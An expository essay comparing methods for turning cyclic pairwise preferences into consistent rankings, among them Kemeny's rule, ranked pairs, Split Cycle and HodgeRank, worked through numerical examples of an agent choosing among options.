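Young and Levenglick describe two traditions in voting theory that go back to eighteenth-century France. Borda ranked options by total points, as Bradley–Terry scores in effect do when each pair has the same number of trials. Condorcet wanted the winner to be the option that beats each rival in a majority vote, if one exists. Young and Levenglick showed that Kemeny's rule combines an attractive feature of each tradition and is the only ranking rule that satisfies the following three conditions.

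Neutrality requires the rule to treat all options alike. Under the Condorcet condition, if a majority prefers one option to another, the ranking never puts the second immediately above the first. If the vote between two neighboring options is tied, swapping them must give an equally good ranking. Consistency requires that if two separate groups of voters arrive at the same ranking, they also arrive at it when they vote together.

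For the example agent, the Condorcet condition excludes every order that reverses two preferences, including the Bradley–Terry order, which puts C immediately above B. The three orders that tie under Slater's rule remain. Consistency explains why the choice among them should depend on margins. For a single agent, the committees become two batches of trials. Suppose the first batch gives the agent's usual figures, so Slater's rule returns the same three orders. In a second batch of the same size, the agent picks C over A, A over B and C over B, each 60% of the time, so Slater's rule returns only C, A, B. This is the only order returned for both batches, so consistency requires it for the pooled data. But the pooled choices still form a cycle, with A over B at 75%, B over C at 55% and C over A at 60%, so Slater's rule again returns three orders. Kemeny's rule reverses the weakest preference,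 B over C, and returns C, A, B.

Consistency offers less protection than it seems to, because it applies only if the two batches share a whole ranking. Agreement about the top option isn't enough. Consider an agent that makes these choices in two batches of equal size:

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(A over B) | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.575 |
| p(B over C) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| p(C over A) | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.525 |
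| Kemeny ranking | A, B, C | A, C, B | C, A, B |

A comes first in each batch, but C comes first when the batches are combined. Young and Levenglick proved that any rule for choosing a winner that always respects Condorcet's principle will sometimes reject a winner on which two groups agree. A researcher who wants to know only an agent's favorite option has less reason to adopt Kemeny's rule than one who wants the full order.

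The other main justification is statistical. Karpinski and Schudy, in *Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament, Kemeny Rank Aggregation*, credit Young with the result that a Kemeny ranking is the most likely true ranking under a simple model of error. Suppose the agent has a fixed order in mind, and in each trial it picks the higher option with the same probability q, which is above one half, whichever pair it faces. If it makes T choices and D of them contradict a given order, the probability of those choices under that order is

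q^(T − D) × (1 − q)^D = q^T × ((1 − q)/q)^D.

Since (1 − q)/q is less than 1, this probability falls as D rises. The most likely order is the one with the fewest disagreements, whatever the exact value of q.

The Bradley–Terry model and the equal-error model can produce different rankings from the same data because they make different assumptions about errors. In the Bradley–Terry model, an agent is less likely to confuse options that are far apart than options that are close together. In the equal-error model, an agent with the order A, B, C mixes up A and C as often as it mixes up A and B, so C's good results against A are no evidence that C belongs above B.

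Neither model describes the example agent well. With 100 trials per pair, the ranking A, B, C disagrees with 100 of the 300 choices, so the best value for q is two thirds. The ranking C, A, B disagrees with 120. With q at two thirds, each extra disagreement halves the likelihood, so the choices are about a million times as likely under A, B, C as under C, A, B. But the same model predicts that the agent will pick A over C about 67 times in 100, and it does so 40 times. The ratio measures only how much better A, B, C fits than C, A, B, and both fit poorly.

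The statistical version also counts trials rather than percentages, so uneven testing can change its result. If the agent chooses between A and C 300 times instead of 100, with the same probabilities, the order A, B, C has 220 disagreements and the order C, A, B has 200, so C, A, B becomes the most likely. The version that weights each pair by its margin still returns A, B, C.

### Can an agent carry out the method?

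Checking every order soon becomes impossible as the number of options grows. Three options have six orders, ten have about 3.6 million, and 20 have more than a billion billion. A better method builds the best order of a set from the best orders of its subsets. For 20 options that means about a million subsets, and the number still doubles with each new option.

There is probably no fast method that finds a minimum feedback arc set in every case. The problem is NP-hard, so a fast general solution would also give fast solutions to a huge range of other problems for which none are known. Computer scientists have known this since the 1970s for graphs in which some pairs have no arrow. Proving it for tournaments, where every pair has exactly one arrow, took much longer. Ailon, Charikar and Newman came close with a proof that relied on randomness. Alon then removed the randomness, as did Charbit,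 Thomassé and Yeo (2007) independently in *The Minimum Feedback Arc Set Problem is NP-hard for Tournaments*.

Both proofs start from a hard graph with missing arrows and replace each option with many copies. They then fill the gaps with arrows so evenly mixed that any order contradicts about half of them. Because that number barely changes from one order to another, anyone who could solve the full tournament could also solve the original graph. These hard cases are large, and most of their comparisons follow no pattern that an order could capture.

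An agent's preferences may be much easier to rank than the worst case. Karpinski and Schudy note that the problem is hard for as few as four voters, but their exact method is fast when the best ranking has few disagreements. They also show that an option in no three-way cycle can be set aside, since some best ranking puts everything that beats it above it and everything it beats below it. In *Computing Slater Rankings Using Similarities Among Candidates*, Conitzer (2005) found a shortcut for groups of options that all have the same results against every outsider. Some Slater ranking keeps such a group together, so the group can be ranked separately and placed as a single block. For example, if an agent preferred every holiday to every gadget, a cycle among the gadgets would not affect the order of the holidays.

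Despite the computational hardness, a researcher can compute a Kemeny ranking for a moderate number of options, and an agent with a few small cycles could arrive at one. But the hardness is evidence against the general claim that agents become consistent by finding their exact Kemeny rankings, because an agent with many overlapping cycles may not have enough time. The agent would also need to know its own choice probabilities for every pair of options. With 100 options, there are 4,950 pairs, and it may never have faced most of them.

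An agent could settle for an approximate solution. *How to rank with few errors* (Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy, 2006) gives a method for finding a ranking whose total disagreement with the choices is as close to the minimum as the user likes. Its running time grows polynomially with the number of options, but very steeply as the tolerance shrinks. The method works for any set of choice probabilities, including those that no panel of consistent experts could produce. One part of it, which dates back to Slater (1961), is a procedure that takes an option out of the current order, puts it back wherever it causes the least disagreement, and repeats until no such move helps. Starting from the Bradley–Terry order A, C, B, this procedure moves C to the end and reaches the Kemeny ranking in one step. It does not require comparing all possible orders, which makes it a more plausible model of an agent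 revising its preferences, but with more options it can get stuck at a suboptimal order that no single move improves.

Ranking options by their total wins is even simpler. *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking* analyzes this method, and Karpinski and Schudy cite its guarantee that the total weight of the preferences it reverses is at most five times the minimum. For the example agent, the method gives the Bradley–Terry order, which reverses 1.4 times the minimum weight.

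These guarantees concern the number of disagreements, however, and two orders with similar numbers of disagreements can be very different. C, A, B has only 20% more disagreements than the Kemeny ranking, yet it puts first the option that the Kemeny ranking puts last. If the aim is to predict what an agent will want after it becomes consistent, an approximation with close to the fewest possible disagreements can still rank the wrong option first.

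### Locking in the strongest preferences first

Ranked pairs, a voting rule that the economist Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987, avoids the search through orders. It takes the preferences one at a time, from largest margin to smallest, and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. For the example agent, it accepts A over B, then B over C, and skips C over A, which gives the order A, B, C, the same as Kemeny's. The two methods always give the same order for a single three-way cycle whose margins all differ, because ranked pairs reaches the weakest preference last and skips it.

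The two rules produce different orders for the agent with four options. Ranked pairs accepts B over C and B over D, then A over B. It skips C over A and D over A, since each would complete a cycle, and finally accepts C over D. The resulting order is A, B, C, D, whereas the Kemeny ranking puts A last. Kemeny's rule gives up a strong preference to keep several weaker ones whenever the weaker ones have a larger total margin, which ranked pairs never does.

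Neither policy is obviously right for repairing preferences. If the preferences for C over A and for D over A are separate evidence that A is a poor option, adding them makes sense. If C and D are versions of nearly the same thing, Kemeny's rule may be counting one consideration twice. We can't tell which case applies from the choice probabilities alone.

Ranked pairs is easy to carry out because at each step the agent only has to check whether a new preference conflicts with those it has accepted. But the agent has to start with its firmest preferences. If it instead took the example's choices in the order C over A, B over C, A over B, it would accept the first two, reject the third, and end with the ranking B, C, A, giving up its 90% preference for A over B.

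*Minimum Weighted Feedback Arc Sets for Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Vahidi and Koutis, 2024) describes a related procedure that breaks cycles in whatever order it finds them. It subtracts a cycle's smallest margin from every preference in that cycle, drops those that reach zero, and repeats until no cycle remains. It then goes back through the dropped preferences, strongest first, and restores any that would not create a cycle.

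For the three-option agent, this drops the preference for C over A and gives the order A, B, C. For the four-option agent, it gives the Kemeny ranking B, C, D, A, because the preference for A over B loses some of its margin to each cycle it belongs to until none is left. The procedure is fast but doesn't always find the best order. On results from college basketball seasons with nearly 300 teams, it took a few seconds and did better than a neural-network method on two of three error measures.

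### Rules that leave a conflict open

Every method so far has returned an order with A above C, although the agent picks C over A 60% of the time. Other rules leave some pairs unsettled. They differ in how many they leave and in whether they treat an unsettled pair as a tie or as a gap. A tie means indifference, so any small improvement to one option would break it. A gap can survive a small improvement, as in the child's choice between the bicycle and the pony, which adding a bell did not settle.

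The crudest rule merges each cycle into a tie. It ranks two options equally whenever chains of preferences lead from each to the other, so the example agent becomes indifferent among A, B and C. A utility function can represent this by giving all three options the same number, but the tie discards the 90% preference for A over B along with the 60% preference for C over A. If a long chain of preferences leads back to its start through one nearly even pair, this rule makes every option in the chain equal.

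The economist Hiroki Nishimura's transitive core leaves some pairs unranked instead. It keeps a preference for A over B only if two conditions hold for every third option X. If the agent likes X at least as much as A, it must also like X at least as much as B, and if it likes B at least as much as X, it must also like A at least as much as X. The example agent prefers C to A but prefers B to C, so the core drops its preference for A over B. The other two preferences fail in the same way, which leaves all three pairs unranked. If the agent also preferred A, B and C to some option D, the core would keep those preferences because the cycle doesn't affect them. Like Slater's rule, the core ignores margins, so it would return the same result if the agent picked A over B 51% of the time.

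Split Cycle, a voting rule by Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit, does use margins. It discards the weakest preference in every cycle and keeps the rest. For the example agent, it discards C over A and keeps A over B and B over C. A wins because no remaining preference ranks another option above it. Unlike ranked pairs, Split Cycle does not then infer that A is better than C, so the remaining preferences are free of cycles but not yet transitive. To make them transitive without giving up another preference, the agent would have to adopt A over C, which produces the Kemeny ranking.

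*The Strong Maximum Circulation Algorithm* (Atkinson, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea of a tie to individual votes. One vote for A over B, one for B over C and one for C over A give no reason to rank any of the three above another, so the three votes cancel. So do a vote for A over B and a vote for B over A. The method cancels as many votes as possible and takes its preferences from the votes that remain. If several ways of canceling reach this maximum, it keeps every preference that survives in at least one of them. Kemeny's rule instead removes the fewest votes needed to break every cycle, whether or not those votes cancel.

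With 100 trials per pair, the example agent has 300 votes. The method can cancel 10 opposing pairs of votes between A and B, 30 between B and C, and 20 between C and A. It can then cancel 40 complete rounds of the cycle. This removes 240 votes and leaves 40 for A over B and 20 for A over C. A ranks first, and the order of B and C is undecided.

This outcome is less cautious than it looks, because the method ranks A above C even though the agent chose C over A 60% of the time, and it drops the 70% preference for B over C. Each cancellation removes one win and one loss from every option involved, so the difference between an option's wins and losses never changes. A has 60 more wins than losses, while B and C have 40 and 20 more losses than wins. The 60 remaining votes are the fewest that can produce those differences. Win totals, which determined the Bradley–Terry scores, therefore affect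 this result too.

Atkinson and colleagues show that canceling as few votes as possible can produce contradictory results, even though it might seem more respectful of the data. It does so here. Removing every cycle requires canceling at least 220 votes. One way of canceling 220 leaves 60 votes for A over B and 20 for B over C, which gives the order A, B, C. Another leaves 40 for A over C, 20 for C over B and 20 for A over B, which gives A, C, B.

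Atkinson and colleagues also explain how their method relates to Kemeny's rule, which gives every contradicted vote the same penalty. Suppose instead that each option gets a score. A vote for one option over another has no penalty if the preferred option scores at least one point higher. Otherwise, the penalty is the number of points by which it falls short of that margin. Finding the scores with the lowest total penalty is the mathematical counterpart (the dual) of canceling as many votes as possible. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, the example agent's votes have a total penalty of 260, of which 180 comes from the 60 votes for C over A. With scores of 1, 0 and 0, the total is 240, the minimum. Moving A and C closer together reduces the penalty on those 60 votes by 60, while putting B level with C adds only 40.

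## What does splitting preferences into a score part and a cyclic part show?

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) introduced HodgeRank, which splits pairwise preferences into two parts. One part consists of differences between scores, and these scores can serve as a cardinal utility function. The other is the cyclic component, which no set of scores can reproduce. For the example agent, the scores give the order A, C, B, the same as the Bradley–Terry model. The cyclic component, which the utility function leaves out, is more than twice as large as the score part when measured by sums of squares.

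### Preferences as flows

HodgeRank starts with a number for the strength of each preference. Write y(A, B) for the strength of the preference for A over B, so that y(B, A) = −y(A, B). Log-odds are one possible measure, and they suit the Bradley–Terry model, which sets them equal to differences between scores. For the example agent,

y(A, B) = 2.197, y(B, C) = 0.847, y(C, A) = 0.405.

Jiang and colleagues picture these strengths as flows along the lines of a graph whose points are the options. If the strengths were differences between scores, they would add up to zero around any loop, just as a hiker who returns to her starting point has climbed as far as she has descended. The agent's strengths add up to 3.450, a sum called the curl of the loop.

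In a currency market, if each strength is the logarithm of an exchange rate, the curl is the logarithm of the factor by which a trader's money grows or shrinks when exchanged around the loop. Jiang and colleagues checked published rates for seven currencies and found no curl beyond rounding error, so nobody could have run a money pump on those rates.

When the curl is not zero, HodgeRank looks for the scores whose differences come closest to the strengths. It minimizes the sum of

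(s(i) − s(j) − y(i, j))²

over all pairs, weighting each pair by its number of comparisons. Suppose all pairs have equal weight. At the minimum, a small change in A's score can't reduce the sum, so A's errors must cancel:

(s(A) − s(B) − y(A, B)) + (s(A) − s(C) − y(A, C)) = 0.

If the scores sum to zero, then s(B) + s(C) = −s(A), and the equation becomes 3 × s(A) = y(A, B) + y(A, C). With n options, the same steps give

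s(i) = (sum of y(i, j) over all rivals j) / n.

Each score is the average strength of the preferences for that option, counting a strength of zero against itself. The example agent's scores are

- A: (2.197 − 0.405) / 3 = 0.60
- B: (−2.197 + 0.847) / 3 = −0.45
- C: (−0.847 + 0.405) / 3 = −0.15

The cyclic component is what remains of the preferences after subtracting the score differences. For each option, these remainders cancel across its comparisons with other options, so the cyclic component favors no option overall.

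The split is unique because the score part and the cyclic part are always at right angles. If we multiply each pair's score difference by its cyclic remainder and add up the products, each option's score is multiplied by that option's net cyclic flow, which is zero, so the total is zero. If there were two different splits, the difference between their score parts would be both a set of score differences and a cyclic flow. It would then be at right angles to itself, which is possible only if it is zero.

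### Subtracting the mean

Score differences always add up to zero around the loop, so with three options, the errors must add up to the curl, whatever the scores. Three numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are equal. Each error is therefore the mean strength around the loop (one third of the curl), which is 1.150 for this agent.

| Preference | Strength | Score part | Cyclic part | Fitted probability |
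|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.197 | 1.047 | 1.150 | 0.74 |
| B over C | 0.847 | −0.303 | 1.150 | 0.42 |
| C over A | 0.405 | −0.745 | 1.150 | 0.32 |

In any three-way cycle, the fit weakens preferences stronger than the mean and reverses those weaker than it. Unless all three are equal, it therefore keeps the direction of the strongest preference and reverses the weakest. The middle preference keeps its direction only if it is stronger than the average of the other two, in which case the order matches the Kemeny ranking. In this example, B over C is weaker than that average, 1.301, so the fit reverses it as well as C over A.

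Oddly, under this rule, a stronger preference for A over B can make the agent lose its preference for B over C, because every extra loss to A lowers B's average. If the agent picked A over B only 75% of the time instead of 90%, the mean would fall to 0.784, the agent would keep its preference for B over C, and the order would be A, B, C.

Jiang and colleagues report a theorem by Saari and Merlin on how far Kemeny rankings can differ from rankings by average margin. Each method always ranks the other's top option above the other's bottom option, but the two orders can otherwise differ in any way. For the example agent, both methods put A above C but place B differently.

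Squaring the errors spreads the change over all three preferences. Jiang and colleagues also consider minimizing the sum of absolute errors, which is less sensitive to outliers. For a three-way cycle with equal weights, this version has many solutions, because any division of the curl among the three preferences gives the same total, as long as none of them becomes stronger. One solution is the equal division in the table. Another keeps A over B and B over C at full strength and changes only C over A. The agent would then pick C over A less than 5% of the time, down from 60%.

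The order of the scores can also depend on the scale used to measure preference strength. HodgeRank also accepts margins as strengths, which makes the scores rescaled win totals. Margins and log-odds give the same order for the example agent, but not for every agent. If the three choice probabilities were 0.95, 0.77 and 0.55, the fit to margins would reverse only the weakest preference, while the fit to log-odds would reverse two. Log-odds stretch the distance between 0.77 and 0.95, which raises the mean strength above that of the middle preference.

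The example agent and the second, invented agent have the same Bradley–Terry fit, but splitting their margins distinguishes them. Their score parts are identical, but the cyclic part is 0.47 on each link for the example agent and −0.53 for the second agent, so the two flows run in opposite directions around the loop.

### A cyclic component without a cycle

Preferences can have a cyclic component without containing a cycle. Singh and Davidov (2026) give an example in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*. They start with preference strengths that fit scores exactly: 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. They then add a multiple of a pure cycle, which strengthens the first two preferences and weakens the third by the same amount.

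| Amount of cycle added | A over B | B over C | A over C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Scores fit exactly |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.75 | Strong transitivity holds |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Only weak transitivity holds |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | −1 | Cycle |

Strong stochastic transitivity fails once the added amount exceeds 0.5, but a cycle appears only once the amount exceeds 2. Between those values, the agent clearly ranks A above B and B above C, but the cyclic component may be large. The violations of strong transitivity that He and Natenzon collected all have a cyclic component of this kind.

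Using HodgeRank to repair preferences is a problem because removing the cyclic component can reorder preferences that were already transitive. Suppose an agent picks A over B 55% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 90%. These preferences contain no cycle, and A beats both rivals. But B's large win over C gives it a score of 0.67, against 0.20 for A, so the fit ranks B first. Kemeny's rule would keep the order A, B, C. Jiang and colleagues note that ranking by averages guarantees only that an option that beats every rival ranks above one that loses to every rival.

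Whether this counts as a fault depends on what the agent's preferences are supposed to satisfy. If the agent needs only a ranking, its preferences were consistent before the fit. They were inconsistent if their strengths are supposed to add up like differences in utility, because then a small preference for A over B and a large one for B over C should give an even larger one for A over C.

### How much any score must discard

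Since the two parts are at right angles, their squared sizes add up, as in Pythagoras's theorem. The cyclic share is the squared size of the cyclic part divided by that of the whole. For the example agent it is

3 × 1.150² / (2.197² + 0.847² + 0.405²) = 3.97 / 5.71 = 0.69.

These scores minimize the squared error, so any utility function must discard at least 69% on this scale. With margins, the minimum is 78%.

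For three equally weighted options, a cyclic share of at most one third rules out a cycle, and a share above two thirds guarantees one. Between those values, there may or may not be a cycle. One strong preference and two very weak ones can form a cycle with a share barely above one third, while Singh and Davidov's example stays free of cycles until its share reaches two thirds.

Jiang and colleagues call the size of the remainder a certificate of reliability for the ranking. They do not assume the cyclic component is noise, and when it is large, they see no reason to think the score part is more informative. By that standard, the order A, C, B is a poor guide to what the example agent wants.

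Jiang and colleagues also propose a test for single pairs, the relative curl, which divides the mean strength around a loop by the fitted score difference. An absolute value above 1 means that the cycle influences that pair more than the scores do. In a ranking of six movies from Netflix ratings, only one pair, *Witness* and *October Sky*, exceeded 1, with values of 3.6 and 4.1 in two different loops. Their scores were 0.107 and 0.111, so even a weak cycle could outweigh the difference. The ranking methods that Jiang and colleagues compared also disagreed about which of the two ranked higher.

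For the example agent, the ratio of the cyclic part to the score part, in absolute value, is 1.10 for A and B, 3.80 for B and C, and 1.54 for C and A. The cyclic part is therefore larger for every pair, though only slightly for A over B, the preference that survives the fit.

The Netflix data also show how much the cyclic share depends on the measure of strength. It was 0.30 when Jiang and colleagues used margins and 0.77 when they used average differences in star ratings. (A third measure gave 1.15, which is impossible for a true share, so these figures may be rough.)

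Cyclic shares are also hard to compare between agents that face different numbers of options. With n options, scores can account for n − 1 independent directions in the data, and cycles take up the other (n − 1)(n − 2)/2. If the strengths were random noise, equally large in every direction, the expected cyclic share would be (n − 2)/n, which is one third for three options and 80% for ten. A share of 50% would therefore be above the level expected from noise for three options, but well below it for ten.

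With more options, a researcher may also want to know where the cycles are. Ten options form 120 triangles but have only 36 independent cyclic directions, so the same cyclic component can arise from many combinations of three-way cycles. For example, a cycle among B, C and D is also the sum of three cycles that each pass through A. Singh and Davidov look for the combination with the fewest cycles, assuming that the simplest account is right. They acknowledge that this assumption generally can't be tested.

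If some pairs were never compared, preferences can also be inconsistent around longer loops that no set of triangles fills in. Jiang and colleagues call this part of the inconsistency harmonic. They suggest that when most inconsistency lies in triangles, a ranking may be reliable for options far apart in it but not for close ones. For example, diners might disagree about hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and about caviar, foie gras and truffles, yet nearly all prefer the second group to the first. But when every pair has been compared, the harmonic part is always zero, so its absence is no evidence that the broad order is sound. The example agent's inconsistency lies entirely in one triangle, and it affects the whole ranking.

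*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) builds the split into a statistical model of wins and losses. The log-odds for each pair are the sum of a score difference, a cyclic term and the effect of any measured features of the pair. The prior keeps most cyclic terms close to zero but lets a few be large if the data support it. The fitted model gives the probability that the true choice probabilities satisfy weak, intermediate or strong transitivity. Where the data don't support a full ranking, it can rank blocks of options or list only the well-supported pairwise preferences. Okahara and colleagues applied it to dominance contests in two groups of animals.

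They also warn that an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to wins and losses does not recover the score part of the log-odds when there is a cyclic component. For the example agent, the Bradley–Terry scores put A 0.69 above B, while the score part puts A 1.05 above B. The scores differ because the Bradley–Terry fit matches total wins, while the score part matches total log-odds, and a cycle affects the two differently.

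### Proposals for repairing preferences

Several writers on AI and rationality have proposed using this split to make an agent's preferences consistent. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* describes a 2020 proposal by Michael Aird and Justin Shovelain for preferences about continuous quantities, such as wealth and security. At each combination of wealth and security, an arrow shows which change the agent would like and how strongly. If the arrows circulate, no utility function can produce them. Aird and Shovelain suggest using the Helmholtz decomposition, the continuous counterpart of HodgeRank, to remove the circulation and derive a utility function from the rest.

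Some of the cyclic part may be worth keeping. A traveler who wants to go from the coast to the mountains, then to the city, then back to the coast may just like variety. Removing the cyclic part of her preferences would leave her with no reason to travel. Her preferences look cyclic if the options are places, but not if they are whole itineraries.

*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* also discusses a 2022 experiment by Jan Kirchner, who trained a neural network to infer utilities from pairwise choices. The network recovered the correct order even when 10% of the choices were random. When Kirchner built a loop into the choices, the network gave the options in the loop similar utilities.

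In an online discussion of these ideas, one commenter imagined two rationality coaches advising someone who prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate, chocolate to mint and mint to vanilla. The first coach uses the Hodge decomposition and recommends treating all three flavors as equally good. The second uses a minimum feedback arc set to keep as many preferences as possible, and recommends reversing one of them. The commenter thought the choice depends on whether one considers it worse to break a cycle arbitrarily or to lose preferences, and added that the first coach's method has the advantage of running in a reasonable time.

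The comparison works well for a perfectly symmetric cycle, where the second coach has no grounds for choosing which preference to reverse. For the example agent, though, the first coach would recommend the order A, C, B instead of indifference. That order reverses two preferences, while the second coach, if he took margins into account, would have good reason to reverse only the preference for C over A.

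*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* compares the same two approaches systematically. Its version of HodgeRank gives every preference a strength of 1 and ranks the options by their scores. This is fast and always returns a single ranking, possibly with ties. Making the fewest changes left an average of 9.4 equally good rankings across all possible sets of preferences among five options, including incomplete sets, and an average of 36.4 across a random sample of sets with seven options.

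The essay also measures how well each method preserves an agent's already consistent preferences. Someone might have consistent preferences among fruits and among dairy products, but not among foods in general, and would presumably want to keep the consistent ones. In random samples with seven options, making the fewest changes preserved such consistent subsets 93% of the time on average, compared with 83% for HodgeRank. The HodgeRank figure is generous because a preference counts as preserved even if it has become a tie.

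No method can preserve every largest consistent subset of the preferences without sometimes returning a very large number of rankings. The essay proves this by stacking three-way cycles so that every option in one cycle beats every option in the next. A largest consistent subset takes one preference from each cycle, so k cycles have 3^k such subsets. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in each cycle, so it can preserve at most 2^k of the subsets. Preserving them all therefore takes at least 1.5^k rankings, which means at least 58 for ten cycles.

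The author was less satisfied with the extension to lotteries, or gambles over outcomes. Lotteries matter because in expected utility theory, the sizes of utility differences get their meaning from choices between gambles. The obvious approach is to apply HodgeRank to the strengths of preferences between outcomes and use the scores as utilities, but this misses some common inconsistencies that don't show up in those preferences.

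The essay's example is the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so an expected utility maximizer can't have both preferences. Yet these people rank the three outcomes consistently, with $5 million first and nothing last, so a graph of their preferences over outcomes has no cycle and can't show the conflict.

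Treating every gamble as a separate option would record it, but there are infinitely many gambles, and niplav, the essay's author, found no method for repairing arbitrary preferences among them. *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, an earlier draft by niplav, suggested drawing arrows over the space of gambles and turning or shrinking them as little as possible, but did not develop the idea into a method.

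For a finite list of gambles, one could still use least squares by requiring each gamble's score to be its expected utility. In the Allais paradox, the two choices then measure the same quantity with opposite signs, and the fit averages them. If the choices are equally strong and no other choices affect the result, the average is zero and the agent becomes indifferent between the gambles in each pair.

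## Which methods keep weak or noisy preferences, and which flatten them?

A fitting method can keep a preference at full strength, keep only its direction, leave the pair undecided, or reverse the preference. The table shows what each method does to the example agent's preferences. The agent picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 70% and C over A 60%. The last column gives the fitted choice probabilities for those three pairs, in that order.

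| Method | Directions kept | Reversed | Left open | Fitted strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | A over B | B over C, C over A | none | 0.67, 0.47, 0.37 |
| Thurstone, Case V | A over B | B over C, C over A | none | 0.67, 0.46, 0.37 |
| Least squares on log-odds | A over B | B over C, C over A | none | 0.74, 0.42, 0.32 |
| Total wins | A over B | B over C, C over A | none | none |
| Kemeny | A over B, B over C | C over A | none | none |
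| Ranked pairs | A over B, B over C | C over A | none | none |
| Slater | any two | any one | none | none |
| Split Cycle | A over B, B over C | none | A and C | none |
| Strong maximum circulation | A over B | C over A | B and C | none |
| Transitive core | none | none | all pairs | none |
| Merging the cycle into a tie | none | none | all pairs tied | none |

Only the three score models return strengths, but for this agent they reverse a second preference. Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs keep the direction of as many preferences as a full ranking can, but their output doesn't show that the agent is surer of A over B than of B over C. Some large differences between the methods, including the one between Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs, don't appear in a single small cycle.

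### A 0.55 preference outside any cycle

Suppose an agent chooses only between tea and coffee, and picks tea 55% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives tea a utility 0.20 higher than coffee's, which reproduces the 55% exactly. Kemeny's rule ranks tea above coffee and would return the same ranking if the agent picked tea 95% of the time.

With more options, Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs still keep the direction of every preference that isn't part of a cycle. Reversing such a preference adds to the total disagreement that Kemeny's rule minimizes, without letting the ranking keep any other preference. Ranked pairs skips a preference only if it would complete a cycle.

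Score models can rank B above A because B has a large win over C, even if A beats both of them and there is no cycle. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) illustrates the same flaw in the Borda method with an election in which one option beats every rival head to head but does not win.

A Bradley–Terry fit to equal numbers of trials per pair can reverse a preference only if strong stochastic transitivity fails. When strong stochastic transitivity holds and A usually beats B, A also does at least as well as B against every other option, so A has more total wins. The fit ranks options by total wins, so it keeps the direction of every preference. It also keeps every strength if, for any three options, the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C.

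Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) give a good argument for respecting even very weak majorities. In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, they look for the ranking that requires the fewest "swaps". For each choice, they count how many of the available options the ranking places above the chosen one, then add up the counts. When the agent only ever faces two options at a time, this is Kemeny's rule with each pair weighted by its number of trials. They prove that it recovers the agent's true order if the agent picks the better option more often than the worse one in every pair, however slight the difference.

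Many kinds of error meet this condition, including random noise in utilities, occasional slips, and carelessness when choosing well takes effort. Apesteguia and Ballester name an important exception, an agent that overlooks options, such as a diner who seldom orders the best dish on the menu because they seldom notice it.

The theorem doesn't apply to the example agent, whose majority choices form a cycle. If that agent had a true order and usually picked the better option in each pair, its majority choices would follow that order.

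### A weak preference in a cycle of strong ones

Now suppose the agent picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and C over A 55%. Most methods do not keep the weak preference for C over A. Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs reverse it, and Split Cycle drops it. Bradley–Terry now also ranks the options A, B, C, because their win totals are 1.35, 1.00 and 0.65. Slater's rule ignores the margins, so it still returns three orders.

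The Bradley–Terry model reverses the agent's slight preference for C over A and makes the reversed preference the strongest of the three. Its fitted probabilities are 0.62 for A over B, 0.62 for B over C and 0.73 for A over C. The model places the options on a single scale, with B between A and C, so the distance from A to C is the sum of the other two distances and has to be the largest.

A preference can also look weak because the agent has rarely had a chance to act on it. In an example from Apesteguia and Ballester, there is a lot of evidence that an agent prefers x to y and y to z, and a little that it prefers z to x. Their method returns the order x, y, z, even though the agent picks z every time it chooses between x and z alone. The evidence is thin only because that choice seldom comes up. Weighting by margins would treat the three pairwise preferences as equally strong.

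They contrast their method with a stricter criterion that the economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed and Green and Hojman developed independently. It ranks one option above another only if the agent never picks the second when the first is available. In the example with x, y and z, the criterion ranks z above x, keeping the preference that the swaps method discards. However, it works poorly for noisy agents. The example agent sometimes picks each option over each of the others, so the criterion would leave all three pairs unranked, including the one with the 90% preference.

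### Many weak preferences against one strong one

Suppose an agent has seven options: X, H and five called Y. It picks X over H 90% of the time, H over each Y 60% of the time, and each Y over X 90% of the time. It chooses evenly between any two Ys. Each Y forms a cycle with X and H, so all five cycles contain the preference for X over H.

Two ways of breaking the cycles overturn little total margin. Reversing X over H overturns a margin of 0.80. Reversing H over all five Ys overturns five margins of 0.20, or 1.00 in total. The table shows what three methods do.

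| Method | Order | X over H | H over each Y | Each Y over X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | none | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Kemeny | H, Ys, X | reversed | kept | kept |
| Ranked pairs | Ys, X, H | kept | reversed | kept |
| Bradley–Terry | Ys, H, X | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.77 |

Kemeny's rule reverses the strong preference for X over H to keep the five weak ones. Ranked pairs accepts all the 90% preferences first, so it has to skip all five weak ones. Bradley–Terry reverses both the strong preference for X over H and the five weak ones. In a round of six comparisons, each Y averages 3.3 wins, H 3.1 and X 1.4, so the Ys rank above H and H ranks above X. X nearly always beats H, but that is only one of its six comparisons, and it does badly in the other five.

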